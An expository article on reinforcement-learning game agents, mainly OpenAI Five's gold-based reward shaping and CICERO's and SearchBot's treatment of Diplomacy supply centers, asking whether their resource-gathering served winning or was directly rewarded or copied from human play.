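AlphaStar received no reward for minerals, but OpenAI's developers rewarded their Dota 2 agent for every piece of gold it gained. They also trained its play without records of human matches, so copying can't explain why it farmed (collected gold and experience from weak enemy units). The remaining explanations are that it farmed because gold was rewarded directly, or because it had learned that richer heroes win more often.

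### Gold, experience and towers

Three paths called lanes connect the two bases, which lie in opposite corners of the map. Each base keeps sending out creeps, small units that no player controls, which walk down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. A hero earns gold from an enemy creep mainly by landing the blow that kills it, called a last hit. To gain experience, the hero only has to be nearby when the creep dies. Gold buys items, and experience raises the hero's level and strengthens its abilities. Players can also kill their own side's weakened creeps, which denies the opponents the gold and part of the experience.

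Each side has three towers in every lane and two more beside its Ancient, the building whose loss ends the game. The outer towers protect the inner ones, so a team has to destroy at least five to reach the Ancient. Towers shoot at enemies and let their owners see the area around them. Destroying the opponents' outer towers lets a team move and farm over more of the map, so holding territory in Dota 2 largely means keeping one's own towers and destroying the enemy's.

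Neither gold nor towers decide the result directly, and a team can lose with more gold than its opponent. But heroes with better items win more fights, so players of every skill level farm gold to buy them.

### What the reward was worth in gold

The developers chose what to reward at the start of the project, using their knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes later. These are the main items in the final version, as Berner and colleagues list them:

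| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining one piece of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Gaining one experience point | 0.002 | The hero that gains it |
| Last hit | −0.16 | The hero that lands it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25, 3 or 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Reducing the Ancient from full health to zero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
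| Winning | 5 | Every hero on the team |

The negative number for last hits offsets only part of the reward for the gold and experience a last hit brings in, so farming still earns a net reward. Berner and colleagues put the total reward for a last hit at about 0.4 after the deduction of 0.16, so the gold and experience must be worth about 0.56, and the deduction removes a little under 30 percent of that.

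OpenAI's 2018 reward table lists last hits at +0.16 instead. With the same gold and experience, a last hit would have been worth about 0.72, nearly twice as much. The 2019 paper explains the minus sign in words, so a misprint there is unlikely. Either the developers reversed the sign between the two versions or the earlier table left out a minus. The 2018 agent may therefore have been rewarded much more heavily for last hits, which affects how to interpret its play.

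Some rewards go to one hero and others to the whole team, so comparing them requires a setting called team spirit. If ρ_i is the reward that hero i earns by itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero finally receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. Suppose one hero gains 100 gold, worth 0.6. With a team spirit of 0, it keeps the whole 0.6. At 0.3 it receives 0.456 and each teammate 0.036, and at 1 all five receive 0.12. Low values help an untrained agent to work out which of its own actions led to a reward. The developers therefore began the final training run at 0.3 and raised the setting to 1, because they ultimately wanted the heroes to act for the team.

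At a team spirit of 1, a piece of gold adds 0.0012 to each hero's reward, whoever picks it up. Winning adds 5. At the start of a match, winning therefore pays as much as one hero's gain of

5 ÷ 0.0012 ≈ 4,167 gold

Destroying a first-tier tower, at 2.25, earns the same reward as gaining 1,875 gold, and destroying a barracks earns the same as gaining 5,000. A win is worth about 63 last hits at 0.4 each, and a first-tier tower about 28. At the earlier team spirit of 0.3, a win would have been worth only about 1,100 of a hero's own gold.

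The developers also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. OpenAI says this kept the two teams from finding situations that benefited both. If both teams farm 10,000 gold undisturbed, neither gains any reward from it. OpenAI Five was therefore rewarded for earning more than its opponents, and it gained as much by keeping 100 gold from them as by collecting 100 itself. The subtraction also gives the losers −5 when the winners get +5. Turning a loss into a win is therefore worth 10 units of reward, the same as about 8,333 gold, and each extra percentage point in the chance of winning is worth about 83 gold.

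These exchange rates hold only at the start. Heroes grow much stronger during a match and collect more of everything, so without a correction most of the reward would come from the last part of the match and the agent would neglect the opening. The developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the match began. A piece of gold gained at minute 20 counts for 36 percent of one gained at the start, and one gained at minute 40 for 13 percent. Towers lose value at the same rate, so a first-tier tower remains worth 1,875 gold throughout, but winning becomes worth more and more gold.

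Discounting has the opposite effect. By the end of OpenAI Five's training, a reward due in 14 minutes counted for about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. The table applies both rules to a match the team wins at minute 40.

| Minute | Gold worth as much as the win, without discounting | With discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,170 | 240 |
| 10 | 6,940 | 810 |
| 20 | 11,570 | 2,770 |
| 30 | 19,290 | 9,440 |
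| 40 | 32,150 | 32,150 |

In the opening minutes, the reward for 240 gold outweighs the reward for winning 40 minutes later. By minute 30, a hero would have to collect more than 9,000 gold to match the reward for winning. So the direct reward for farming was strongest early in the match, which is also when farming leaves the most time to benefit from stronger heroes. An agent that farmed for the direct reward and one that farmed to win would both concentrate on gold at the start.

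### When a shaped reward leaves the goal unchanged

Developers can reward progress without changing which policy is best, provided that the extra reward has a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified that form, now called potential-based shaping. The developers choose a potential function Φ, which gives every state of the game a score. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

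F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward shrinks for each step that the agent has to wait for it.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 0.006 for each piece of gold a hero is holding. The hero receives 6 when it gains 1,000 gold, and loses 6 when it spends them. Over a match that passes through the states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + [Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

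Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If the potential is zero when the match ends, only −Φ(s_0) remains, which the agent's actions don't affect. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect as adding the same constant to every policy's total reward. The constant therefore doesn't change which policies are best.

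Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each step takes back the potential that the previous step added. No step follows the last one, so any potential left at the end of the match stays in the total unless the developers set it to zero.

Extra rewards that are not potential-based may make the best policy one that is worse under the original reward, unless more is known about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. For example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal may learn to ride in a loop and collect the reward for progress repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this because riding away from the goal subtracts the reward that riding toward it added.

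Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that certain learners given a potential-based reward behave as if they had received no extra reward but had started with different estimates of how good each state is. If the potential were based on gold, such an agent would start by assuming that gold is useful and would correct the assumption if it turned out to be wrong. Heavy farming at the end of training would then be good evidence that farming helped the agent win.

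OpenAI Five's reward doesn't support that conclusion. Berner and colleagues write that they modeled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantees do not apply. They don't say why, but the most obvious reason is that the agent kept its reward for gold when the match ended. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that the best policy can change when matches end in states whose potential isn't zero.

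In a simplified comparison that ignores the decay, the discounting and all rewards except those for gold and the result, a losing team can receive more reward than a winning one. A team that wins after earning 5,000 more gold than its opponents receives 6 for the gold and 5 for the win, a total of 11. A team that loses after earning 15,000 more gold than its opponents receives 18 for the gold and −5 for the loss, a total of 13. Under potential-based shaping, the gold rewards would cancel out by the end of the game, leaving 5 for the win and −5 for the loss.

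Such a choice would rarely arise in practice, because a team that is far richer usually wins. Still, if a team earned 500 gold a minute more than its opponents for 40 minutes, each of its heroes would receive a reward of about 10 for the gold even with the decay, as much as the difference in reward between losing and winning.

Other features of the reward would not break the guarantee by themselves, though they look suspicious. The agent kept its reward after spending the gold, so the potential can't have been the gold it held. But *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the potential may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the developers could have used the total gold earned and removed it at the end. The decay isn't necessarily a problem either, since potentials may also change with time, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving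 Reward Shaping* (2025) notes. It is a more serious problem that the 1999 guarantee was for a single agent, as Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) point out, because a Dota 2 match has ten heroes who respond to one another.

Developers sometimes give up the guarantee deliberately because a reward that the agent keeps can speed up learning more. It is not clear from OpenAI's account whether it made that choice or simply found a reward that worked.

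During development, a team member accidentally replaced 128 of the network's learned parameters with zeros, and the altered agent won about 55 percent of its games against the original. Training had never produced this improvement, and Berner and colleagues believe this was because the change raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same.

Mistakes in the reward could also go unnoticed. In 2018, OpenAI found a bug that had been giving the agent a large negative reward for reaching level 25, then the highest level. That version had still beaten amateur teams, so anyone inferring its goal from its victories would have missed the penalty for gaining too much experience. OpenAI doesn't report whether its heroes learned to stop short of that level.

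### What OpenAI Five gave up gold for

Blitz, a professional commentator who watched OpenAI Five's test matches, estimated that the version OpenAI described in June 2018 was around the median for Dota players at last-hitting, the skill most closely tied to gold. It still won two of its first three matches against a semi-professional team in the 99th percentile. If the developers were adding 0.16 to the reward for each last hit at that time, the extra reward had not made the agent especially good at last-hitting. This may show only that the skill was hard to learn, since it requires precise timing.

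The same version passed up gold to gain control of the map. Its heroes grouped together to attack towers, which took time they could have spent killing creeps. OpenAI saw this as evidence that the agent was sacrificing short-term rewards for long-term ones.

But destroying towers was rewarded too. In the final version of the reward, if five heroes each gave up 300 gold to destroy a first-tier tower, the team would lose the reward for 1,500 gold and receive the equivalent of 1,875, so its total reward would rise even if the tower had no effect on the result of the game. Two-thirds of the reward for a building arrives gradually as the building loses health, so the team wouldn't have to wait long for most of it. The five towers that a team must destroy to reach the Ancient are together worth 14.25 before the decay, nearly three times the reward for winning. Giving up gold for towers therefore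 doesn't show that the agent valued territory only as a means to winning.

The agent's fast pace has a similar explanation. OpenAI noticed that it moved on from the opening sooner than its opponents, by ambushing heroes and attacking towers before the other team could organize a response. Destroying a first-tier tower earned a reward of about 1.7 at minute 5 but about 1.0 at minute 15. Attacking early may well have been good strategy, but the shrinking reward also gave the agent a direct incentive to do it.

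OpenAI Five's lane trading is harder to explain by its reward. Each team has a safe lane, where its heroes can usually farm with the least danger. The agent repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to control the opponents', which forced fights onto the side that was harder for them to defend. Professionals had adopted the same tactic in the preceding few years. The reward included nothing for controlling a lane as such. Because of the subtraction, losing a first-tier tower lowers the reward by as much as destroying one raises it, so an even exchange of towers yields no net reward. The agent must have gained in some other way, perhaps by restricting its opponents' gold, winning more fights or improving its chances in the match. OpenAI's description doesn't separate these possibilities.

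Who received the gold is more informative than how much the team collected. In human play, support heroes usually leave gold and experience to their teammates. The 2018 agent gave its supports a lot of both early in the game. According to OpenAI, this made its strength in fights peak sooner, and it used the advantage to win quickly. Berner and colleagues observed that by 2019 the agent was concentrating resources on its strongest heroes, as people commonly do.

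When team spirit is 1, the reward for 100 gold is the same whichever hero collects it, so any preference for one hero to collect it must come from how the gold is used afterwards. Such a preference is one of the better signs that OpenAI Five treated gold as a means. The goal may still have been another rewarded event, such as a kill or a destroyed tower, rather than winning. The agent may also have formed some of its habits earlier in training, when team spirit was lower and each hero's reward depended more on its own gold.

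Farming also changed during training. At first the agent preferred large fights to saving up resources. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but it fell far behind opponents who avoided fights, and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later it pressed its advantage when ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. The developers kept much the same list of rewards throughout, so the reward for gold alone doesn't explain the change. But they also made the agent look further ahead, from about one minute to 14. This would have given more weight to every delayed benefit of gold, including the further gold and towers that a richer hero can take.

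The reward was also partly designed to spread the heroes across the map. At one stage of training, all five stayed together in a single lane and fought anyone who approached. Berner and colleagues explain that this brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources from the other two lanes. They therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes during training and deducted 0.15 from the reward for every second it spent elsewhere. In a later test, agents trained without these assignments became about as skilled, so the penalty may have been unnecessary. But the test measured only skill, so it doesn't show whether the heroes would have spread out without the penalty.

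We can learn less from the agent's spending than from its gathering, because a script bought most items in an order fixed beforehand for each hero. From December 2018, the agent did control buyback, which is paying gold to revive a dead hero immediately. Buyback used up gold, but it doesn't show that the agent treated gold only as a means to an end, because spending gold didn't reduce the reward the agent had already received.

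### Training without a reward for gold

OpenAI twice trained an agent with a sparse reward, once in a one-on-one version of the game and once with full teams. Neither run included a reward for gold, experience, last hits or towers.

The usual one-on-one agent received a shaped reward for last hits and kills, among other things. When OpenAI trained an agent with rewards only for winning and losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while midway. It still reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, compared with 90 for the best agent with the shaped reward. Last hits, which earn gold, are an important part of one-on-one play, so the agent could hardly have become that good without collecting any gold. Whether it collected as much as the agent with the shaped reward is unknown.

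In the five-hero run, a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues set the additional rewards to zero. The agent reached a rating of 155, compared with 0 for an agent that plays at random, about 100 to 105 for a hand-written bot, and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. A player rated 8.3 points higher than its opponent wins about 80 percent of the time, so the agent could beat the bot consistently, which surprised the researchers. It was still far from expert, since the bot could defeat only beginners and OpenAI Five was rated almost 100 points higher. The one-on-one ratings use a different scale, so the 70 in that game can't be compared with the 155 in this one.

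The 99-point gap between the sparse agent and the final one does not measure how much the shaped reward contributed, because the final agent also trained for ten months on far more computing power. A fairer comparison is with a small run that used the shaped reward, whose agent needed much less experience than the sparse agent to reach the same skill. But these two agents also differed in how far ahead they looked, which was about three minutes with the shaped reward and an hour with the sparse one. The sparse agent needed the longer horizon because, with a three-minute horizon, a win 40 minutes away would have counted for about two millionths of its value.

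Berner and colleagues watched the sparse agent's games and thought it played less effectively at the beginning but had learned to coordinate fights toward the end. Heroes normally build up their gold and experience early, so the agent may have farmed less or worse, but it may just as well have farmed a reasonable amount and lost its early fights. An agent trained on a sparse reward also learns the opening most slowly, because the most time passes between a mistake there and the result.

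Neither OpenAI nor Berner and colleagues report how much gold the sparse agents earned per minute. Comparing that figure with the one for equally skilled agents trained on the shaped reward would show how much of the farming depended on being rewarded. A run that removed only the reward for gold would separate its effect from that of the reward for towers. Because the script spent the gold, even a sparse agent could discover that gold was useful without first learning what to buy. Gold that a hero picked up by accident could become an item that made the next fight easier.

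OpenAI saw agents learn creep blocking, a smaller advantage on the map, both with and without a specific reward for it. Creep blocking means walking in front of one's own creeps to slow them down, so that the fighting in the lane takes place closer to one's own tower. The developers had taught it to their one-on-one agent by rewarding the behavior. A two-on-two agent later learned it without that reward. OpenAI doesn't specify what else that agent was rewarded for, so it may have learned to block creeps because this brought it more gold.

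## Are supply centers in Diplomacy a resource or the score?

Supply centers in Diplomacy are both a resource and the score. Each one supports one army or fleet, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34, so CICERO had two reasons to capture them. Gold in Dota 2 doesn't count toward victory, although OpenAI rewarded its agent for it.

### How players gain and lose centers

The board is a map of Europe divided into 75 land and sea provinces. The seven players control Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, and each begins in 1901 with three or four centers and the same number of units. Every spring and fall, the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then all submit their orders at once, with no obligation to keep their promises.

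A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighboring province or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. A unit can dislodge a defender only if it has more support than the defender. That support can come from another player's units, so players who can't advance alone bargain for help.

A player who has a unit in someone else's center after the fall turn takes ownership of that center. In winter, players with more centers than units may build new units, but only in vacant home centers they still control. Players with more units than centers must remove the excess. A capture can therefore strengthen one army and weaken another.

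### What is one more center worth?

A player who reaches 18 centers receives the whole score. More often, nobody reaches 18, and a scoring system divides the points when the players agree to a draw or the game reaches an end date.

CICERO's league used sum-of-squares scoring. If C_i is the number of centers that player i controls, that player's share of the score is

C_i² ÷ (C_1² + C_2² + … + C_7²)

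Suppose one player is out of the game and the other six hold 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 centers. The squares of these counts add up to 238, so the leader scores 100 ÷ 238, or 42.0 percent. If the leader takes one center from the player with 8, the leader's square rises to 121 and the total to 244, which gives a score of 49.6 percent.

Under this system, taking a center from an opponent always raises a player's score, because the square of the player's own center count grows and the square of the opponent's shrinks. The size of the gain depends on who takes the center and who loses it. The leader would rise to only 47.3 percent by taking one from the player with 2 centers. If the player with 2 took one from the player with 8, the smaller player's score would rise from 1.7 to just 3.9 percent.

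The other common system is draw-size scoring, in which all the survivors of a draw share the points equally, however many centers they hold (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020, *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*). *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a third system, which divides the points in proportion to centers. The table applies all three to the leader in the example.

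| Scoring system | Score with 10 centers | Score with 11 centers |
|---|---|---|
| Draw-size | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Proportional | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| Sum-of-squares | 42.0% | 49.6% |

With draw-size scoring, a center affects the result only if it brings a player to 18 or decides who survives. The leader could raise every survivor's share to 20 percent by eliminating the player with 2 centers, but an eleventh center is valuable only as a means to winning or surviving. With sum-of-squares scoring, it is still a means to those ends, but it also counts directly toward the score.

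CICERO's league games ended after 1908, so centers captured later had less value as resources. A center captured in 1901 could support a new unit for the 14 spring and fall turns from 1902 to 1908, while one captured in 1907 could do so for only two. A center captured in 1908 came too late to support any new unit, but it added as much to the final score as one held since 1901.

In the ten-minute game described earlier, an agent that bought workers in the last minute showed that it was not playing to win. Capturing a center in the last year of a Diplomacy game is not similar evidence under sum-of-squares scoring, because the center improves the agent's result. Under draw-size scoring, the capture would be such evidence if it could neither produce a win nor change who survived.

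### Which score did CICERO maximize?

CICERO chose its orders using a value model, a network that predicts each player's final score from the current position. It first predicted what the other players would do that turn. Then it compared up to 35 plausible sets of orders for its own units and picked the set with the highest predicted score, with a slight preference for orders that people would give. Meta's researchers trained the value model on games in which the agent played against itself while staying close to human play.

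The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* states that games in the experiments used sum-of-squares scoring and ended in 1908. Its sections on training do not name the scoring system for the self-play games, but it was probably the same, so the value model probably learned to predict sum-of-squares scores. If so, CICERO was trained on the same score that the league used, and that score rose with every center it held at the end of the game.

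The value model's prediction doesn't separate a center's value as score from its value as a resource, and CICERO needed only the total to choose its orders. Suppose the model predicts that CICERO will get 30 percent of the score in one position and 34 percent in another where the only difference is that it has one more center. Some of the difference would come from the chance that CICERO still holds that center in 1908, and some from what the extra unit might achieve before then.

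An experimenter might be able to tell whether CICERO treats supply centers as a resource or as the score, because its value model also receives the year and one of two scoring settings, presumably sum-of-squares and draw-size. Meta published CICERO's code, so others could run it on the same positions from game year 1908 under both settings. If CICERO fought equally hard for extra centers under draw-size scoring, it would be acquiring them out of habit or for their own sake. But if all the self-play games used the same setting, the network may have learned little about the other, and the comparison would be hard to interpret.

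### How did earlier agents' rewards treat centers?

Paquette and colleagues built DipNet, an agent that played a version of the game without messages. They first trained it to imitate people, then trained a copy further through self-play. The copy received +1 for each center it gained and −1 for each it lost. A second reward came at the end of the game, when a solo winner received 34 points and players in a draw divided 34 points in proportion to their centers. They used the average of the two rewards.

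The rewards for gains and losses cancel whenever a center changes hands and comes back. Leaving aside any discounting, they add up over the game to the final number of centers minus the starting number. If a player starts with C_0 centers and ends with C_T in a draw, and the players between them own all 34, the total reward is

½(C_T − C_0) + ½C_T = C_T − ½C_0

Each additional center in a draw is therefore worth one point, half for capturing it and half for the final result. This resembles the potential-based shaping described in the previous section, with the number of centers as the potential. But the potential is not subtracted at the end, so the agent keeps the reward for its centers, just as OpenAI Five kept its reward for gold.

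The 18th center still added far more reward than any other. An agent that started with 3 centers would receive 15.5 points for a draw with 17 centers and 24.5 for a win with 18, a difference of 9 points. This gave DipNet a strong incentive to win, but its reward is enough to explain why it took centers even when it could not win.

SearchBot, Gray and colleagues' agent, is more informative because most of its games used a different score from its training. Gray and colleagues trained its value model to predict sum-of-squares scores from human games. SearchBot then played 116 games against people, again without messages and mostly under draw-size scoring. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57, with an average score of 26.6 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for an average player. When Gray and colleagues rescored every game by sum-of-squares, its average rose to 30.9 percent.

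Wins are worth 100 percent under either system. If losses are worth nothing, the whole increase comes from draws, where SearchBot averaged about 35 percent under draw-size scoring and 46 percent under sum-of-squares. SearchBot must therefore have tended to finish draws with more centers than the other survivors, although the surplus added nothing to its score under draw-size scoring. This is what one would expect of an agent that kept pursuing its training objective in games scored differently. But an agent trained on draw-size scoring might also have built up a surplus, either to protect itself or by trying to reach the 18 centers needed to win.

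The researchers' rule for ending games complicates this further. They submitted a draw on SearchBot's behalf if it had gone two years without gaining a center, or if it expected a lower sum-of-squares score from playing on. So SearchBot stayed in a game partly because it was still gaining centers.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who later worked on CICERO, commented on a selection of SearchBot's games. In one, SearchBot, playing France, kept attacking Germany when it needed to help Italy stop another player from reaching 18 supply centers. Goff called this "AI greed" and suggested that the researchers look at the reward. But a rival's solo win leaves everyone else with nothing under sum-of-squares scoring too, so an agent that estimated its score correctly would have had reason to stop the rival.

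Gray and colleagues saw the same failing in other endgames and suggested several causes. They confirmed that in some positions none of the orders SearchBot considered could have prevented the loss. The network had also been trained on fewer late positions, and it may have predicted poorly how players would respond to attacks. SearchBot may therefore have looked greedy because it failed to find the right move or to foresee the consequences of the wrong one.

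In the game that Goff rated highest, by contrast, SearchBot played England and several times passed up chances to attack Russia. Goff praised that restraint, and England won with 18 centers. These are one expert's impressions of a few games, but they show that the same agent could both overreach and hold back.

### What did CICERO do with its centers?

CICERO played 40 league games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged 25.8 percent of the score, compared with 12.4 percent for its human opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

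Part of the gap between those two averages arises because the seven players' shares in a game add up to 100 percent, so anything CICERO gained left less for the other six. CICERO scored about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3 percent.

These scores can't be used to tell how many centers CICERO usually held. In the earlier example, the player with 8 centers scores 26.9 percent, close to CICERO's average, but an agent that won a quarter of its games outright and finished with almost nothing in the rest would average about the same. Center counts for each year of the 40 games would show how fast CICERO grew and whether it slowed down once it was ahead.

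A leader has reason to slow down. Paquette and colleagues note that players often work together to stop whoever is in front, so a capture that alarms three neighbors may lose the leader more centers than it gains. Sum-of-squares scoring instead encourages the leader to keep expanding, since an extra center is worth more to a leader than to a player with very few. If CICERO did slow down when ahead, it may have predicted resistance or learned caution from the human games in its training.

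*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* does include a position in which CICERO's choice depended on a single message. CICERO was playing France and was locked in a fight with England that both sides would have gained by ending. It proposed a truce, and the researchers compared its plans after three different replies:

| England's reply | CICERO's plan |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO's fleet withdraws | Withdraws the fleet to the North Atlantic and begins moving its armies away from the coast |
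| Refuses, because it expects a betrayal | Attacks Edinburgh with the fleet and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees to leave if CICERO moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are |

Edinburgh, Kiel and Holland are all supply centers. CICERO gave up an attack on Edinburgh when it expected England to retreat, so it did not go for every center within reach. It refused to leave Kiel and Holland unguarded because this would have made it too vulnerable. The board was identical in all three cases, so the differences came from how CICERO expected England to behave. Giving up the attack was still compatible with trying to hold as many centers as possible in 1908, since a truce would free CICERO's units to capture others.

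CICERO also bargained over centers directly. In a test game against some of the researchers, it again played France and told Turkey that it needed Tunis "for now". When Turkey objected, CICERO suggested Serbia and Rome as alternatives and explained which fleet moves would lead to Rome. Turkey accepted the plan, so CICERO kept a center by helping a possible ally take one from another player. But its claim to "need" Tunis is weak evidence of what it valued, because the sentence came from a language model trained on players' messages.

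### What remains a means to an end?

Alliances, support for other players' units and positions in provinces without supply centers add nothing to the score under any of these systems. When an agent seeks them, it can't be because they count directly toward winning.

Pursuing supply centers isn't enough to do well in Diplomacy. Paquette and colleagues tested GreedyBot, a program that tried to conquer neighboring centers but couldn't support attacks. When one GreedyBot played against six copies of DipNet trained only by imitation, it never won and was eliminated in 91.5 percent of 1,000 games. A program that gave random orders did only slightly worse and was eliminated in 95.6 percent. The result doesn't separate the effect of pursuing centers from that of being unable to coordinate, but it does show that a player who heads straight for centers without support rarely keeps them.

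A unit that supports another player's unit can't move that turn. CICERO supported other players' units an average of 6.9 times per league game, about as often as its human opponents did. On average, about 1.5 of the supports it gave or received per game changed the outcome of a move or a defense, compared with 1.7 for the humans. The researchers also computed the orders CICERO would have given before each round of negotiation. Those orders contained fewer supports for other players, and only 1.1 per game would have changed an outcome, so negotiation made CICERO's cooperation more effective.

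Some of this help could have benefited the helper even without a lasting alliance. In the earlier example, suppose the leader with 10 centers helps the player with 2 take one from the player with 8. The leader gains no center, but its score rises from 42.0 to 43.9 percent because its strongest rival has lost one. To show that an agent supports others to build trust, an observer would need cases in which the support brought no such immediate benefit.

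Training with a reward for centers did not make DipNet better at cooperating. After self-play, the share of its support orders that went to other players rose from 7.4 to 9.1 percent, but the share of those that made a difference fell from 10.2 to 5.3 percent. Paquette and colleagues point to a known weakness of the learning method, which also fails to find cooperative strategies in much simpler games. Another possible explanation is that the direct reward for captures steered training away from slower forms of cooperation.

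CICERO negotiated to raise its score largely because its developers designed it to. Before sending a message, it predicted how the message would affect the other players' orders, and it discarded messages that would lower its own expected score. It planned its messages only around the current turn and did not model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Some of its alliances may have lasted for game years, but it had no explicit plan to build or maintain them.

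In simulated games against six agents that imitated humans, one CICERO agent scored 32.0 percent when it sent messages and 13.7 percent when it stayed silent. The size of this gap is a misleading measure of how much talking helps, because the imitation agents responded to the number of messages and hardly at all to their content. Against six copies of CICERO, sending more messages made almost no difference.

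Position is most clearly a means, since 41 of the 75 provinces have no supply center. A fleet in the English Channel adds nothing to its owner's score, but it can threaten London or Brest. When CICERO agreed to withdraw from its fight with England, both sides were bargaining over where fleets would be at sea. Goff criticized SearchBot for neglecting position in a game it played as Austria. It collected centers in the east but did not try to get past the lines where opponents could block it, so it did little to prepare for capturing an eighteenth center.

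An agent that occupies a province with no supply center, such as the English Channel, in order to reach provinces that have one is treating territory as a means. CICERO could have learned to do this through self-play. But it chose mainly among orders that people were likely to give, and people also send fleets to the English Channel, so its moves there could instead reflect imitation of human play.

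## How much of the acquisitive play was copied from human games?

CICERO may send a fleet to the English Channel only because people do, and the same doubt applies to anything else an agent learned partly from human games. If an agent merely copied expansion and conquest from people, its games show how people play rather than what a learning system arrives at when it pursues a goal.

OpenAI Five and AlphaZero learned to play without human games. AlphaStar and CICERO started from records of human games, and their developers kept them close to human play during later training.

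### What did AlphaStar take from human players?

Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network on 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22 percent of the ranking. It learned to predict a player's next action from what that player could observe at the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 16,000 matches won by players rated above 6,200, about the rating AlphaStar eventually reached. This raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite bot from 87 to 96 percent.

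After learning to copy strong players, AlphaStar was still weaker than they were. Its three versions, one for each race, were rated between 3,544 and 3,947 after fine-tuning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same pattern in other games, where models that imitate experts play much worse than the experts. Much of AlphaStar's strength therefore came from its later training, but its habit of expanding may still have come from imitation.

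The penalty for drifting from human play applied throughout that later training and compared AlphaStar's action probabilities with those of the imitation model. If the imitation model built a second base in a certain position 70 percent of the time and AlphaStar moved to 20 percent, the penalty would apply even if the change made no difference to AlphaStar's chances of winning. The penalty could thus preserve a human habit that had no effect on results.

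The reward for following a human strategy was based on the build order of a human match (the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed) and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the match.

For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn AlphaStar's list into the human's. If the human built a second base as the tenth item and AlphaStar built a soldier instead, that one change would lose AlphaStar some reward. The other list probably encouraged expansion less, because it seems to have recorded which kinds of building appeared but not how many of each. Each of the two rewards was active with 25 percent probability, so at least half the time AlphaStar received neither.

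AlphaStar had no human strategy to follow in its online matches against people and chose its own, but its training on human games still affected how it played. It could select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, yet it did not seem to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to what it had learned from people. A copied habit can therefore persist through 44 days of training to win, even when the agent has other options.

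### What happened when AlphaStar had no human data?

In an ablation, Vinyals and colleagues added the uses of human data one at a time and measured each resulting agent by Elo, a rating calculated from match results. On their scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no training to win | 936 |
| Imitation, then training to win | 1,020 |
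| Imitation, then training to win with the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| All of these, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Human data clearly made AlphaStar much stronger, but this doesn't show that an agent trained without it has no tendency to gather resources. The agent without human data was rated 149, while the weakest built-in bot, Very Easy, scored 418 on the same scale. An agent rated that low has barely learned to play StarCraft II, so its behavior isn't evidence of how a competent player would act without human examples.

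Vinyals and colleagues report that agent's rating but nothing about its economy, and the rating doesn't show whether it gathered minerals. It might have mined for whole matches without building an army, or left its workers idle.

The experiment was also much smaller than AlphaStar's full training. It used one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and left out the specialized opponents that searched for weaknesses in the main agents. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, which would take a little over two days at the full run's reported rate of 50,000 steps a second per agent. The full run lasted 44 days. An agent without human data might have learned the game eventually. OpenAI's sparse-reward Dota 2 agent learned to beat a scripted bot without human matches, though a script bought its items.

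The middle rows of the table are harder to interpret than the first. Training to win added 464 points when the penalty held the agent to human play, but only 84 without it. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the human data kept a wide variety of strategies in use throughout training. An agent without the penalty could settle on a few strategies early and never learn to use or counter the others. The penalty may therefore have helped AlphaStar learn which human strategies worked, and also preserved some that made no difference.

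### How did CICERO weigh human moves against good ones?

Meta's researchers had records of 125,261 Diplomacy games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included messages between the players. They trained a model on these to predict what people would do in a given position, and used its predictions as an anchor for CICERO's planning.

The planning method is called piKL, and it comes from Jacob and colleagues. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also stays close to human play. If π is the player's policy and τ is the policy predicted from human games, the player maximizes

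expected score of π − λ × D_KL(π ‖ τ)

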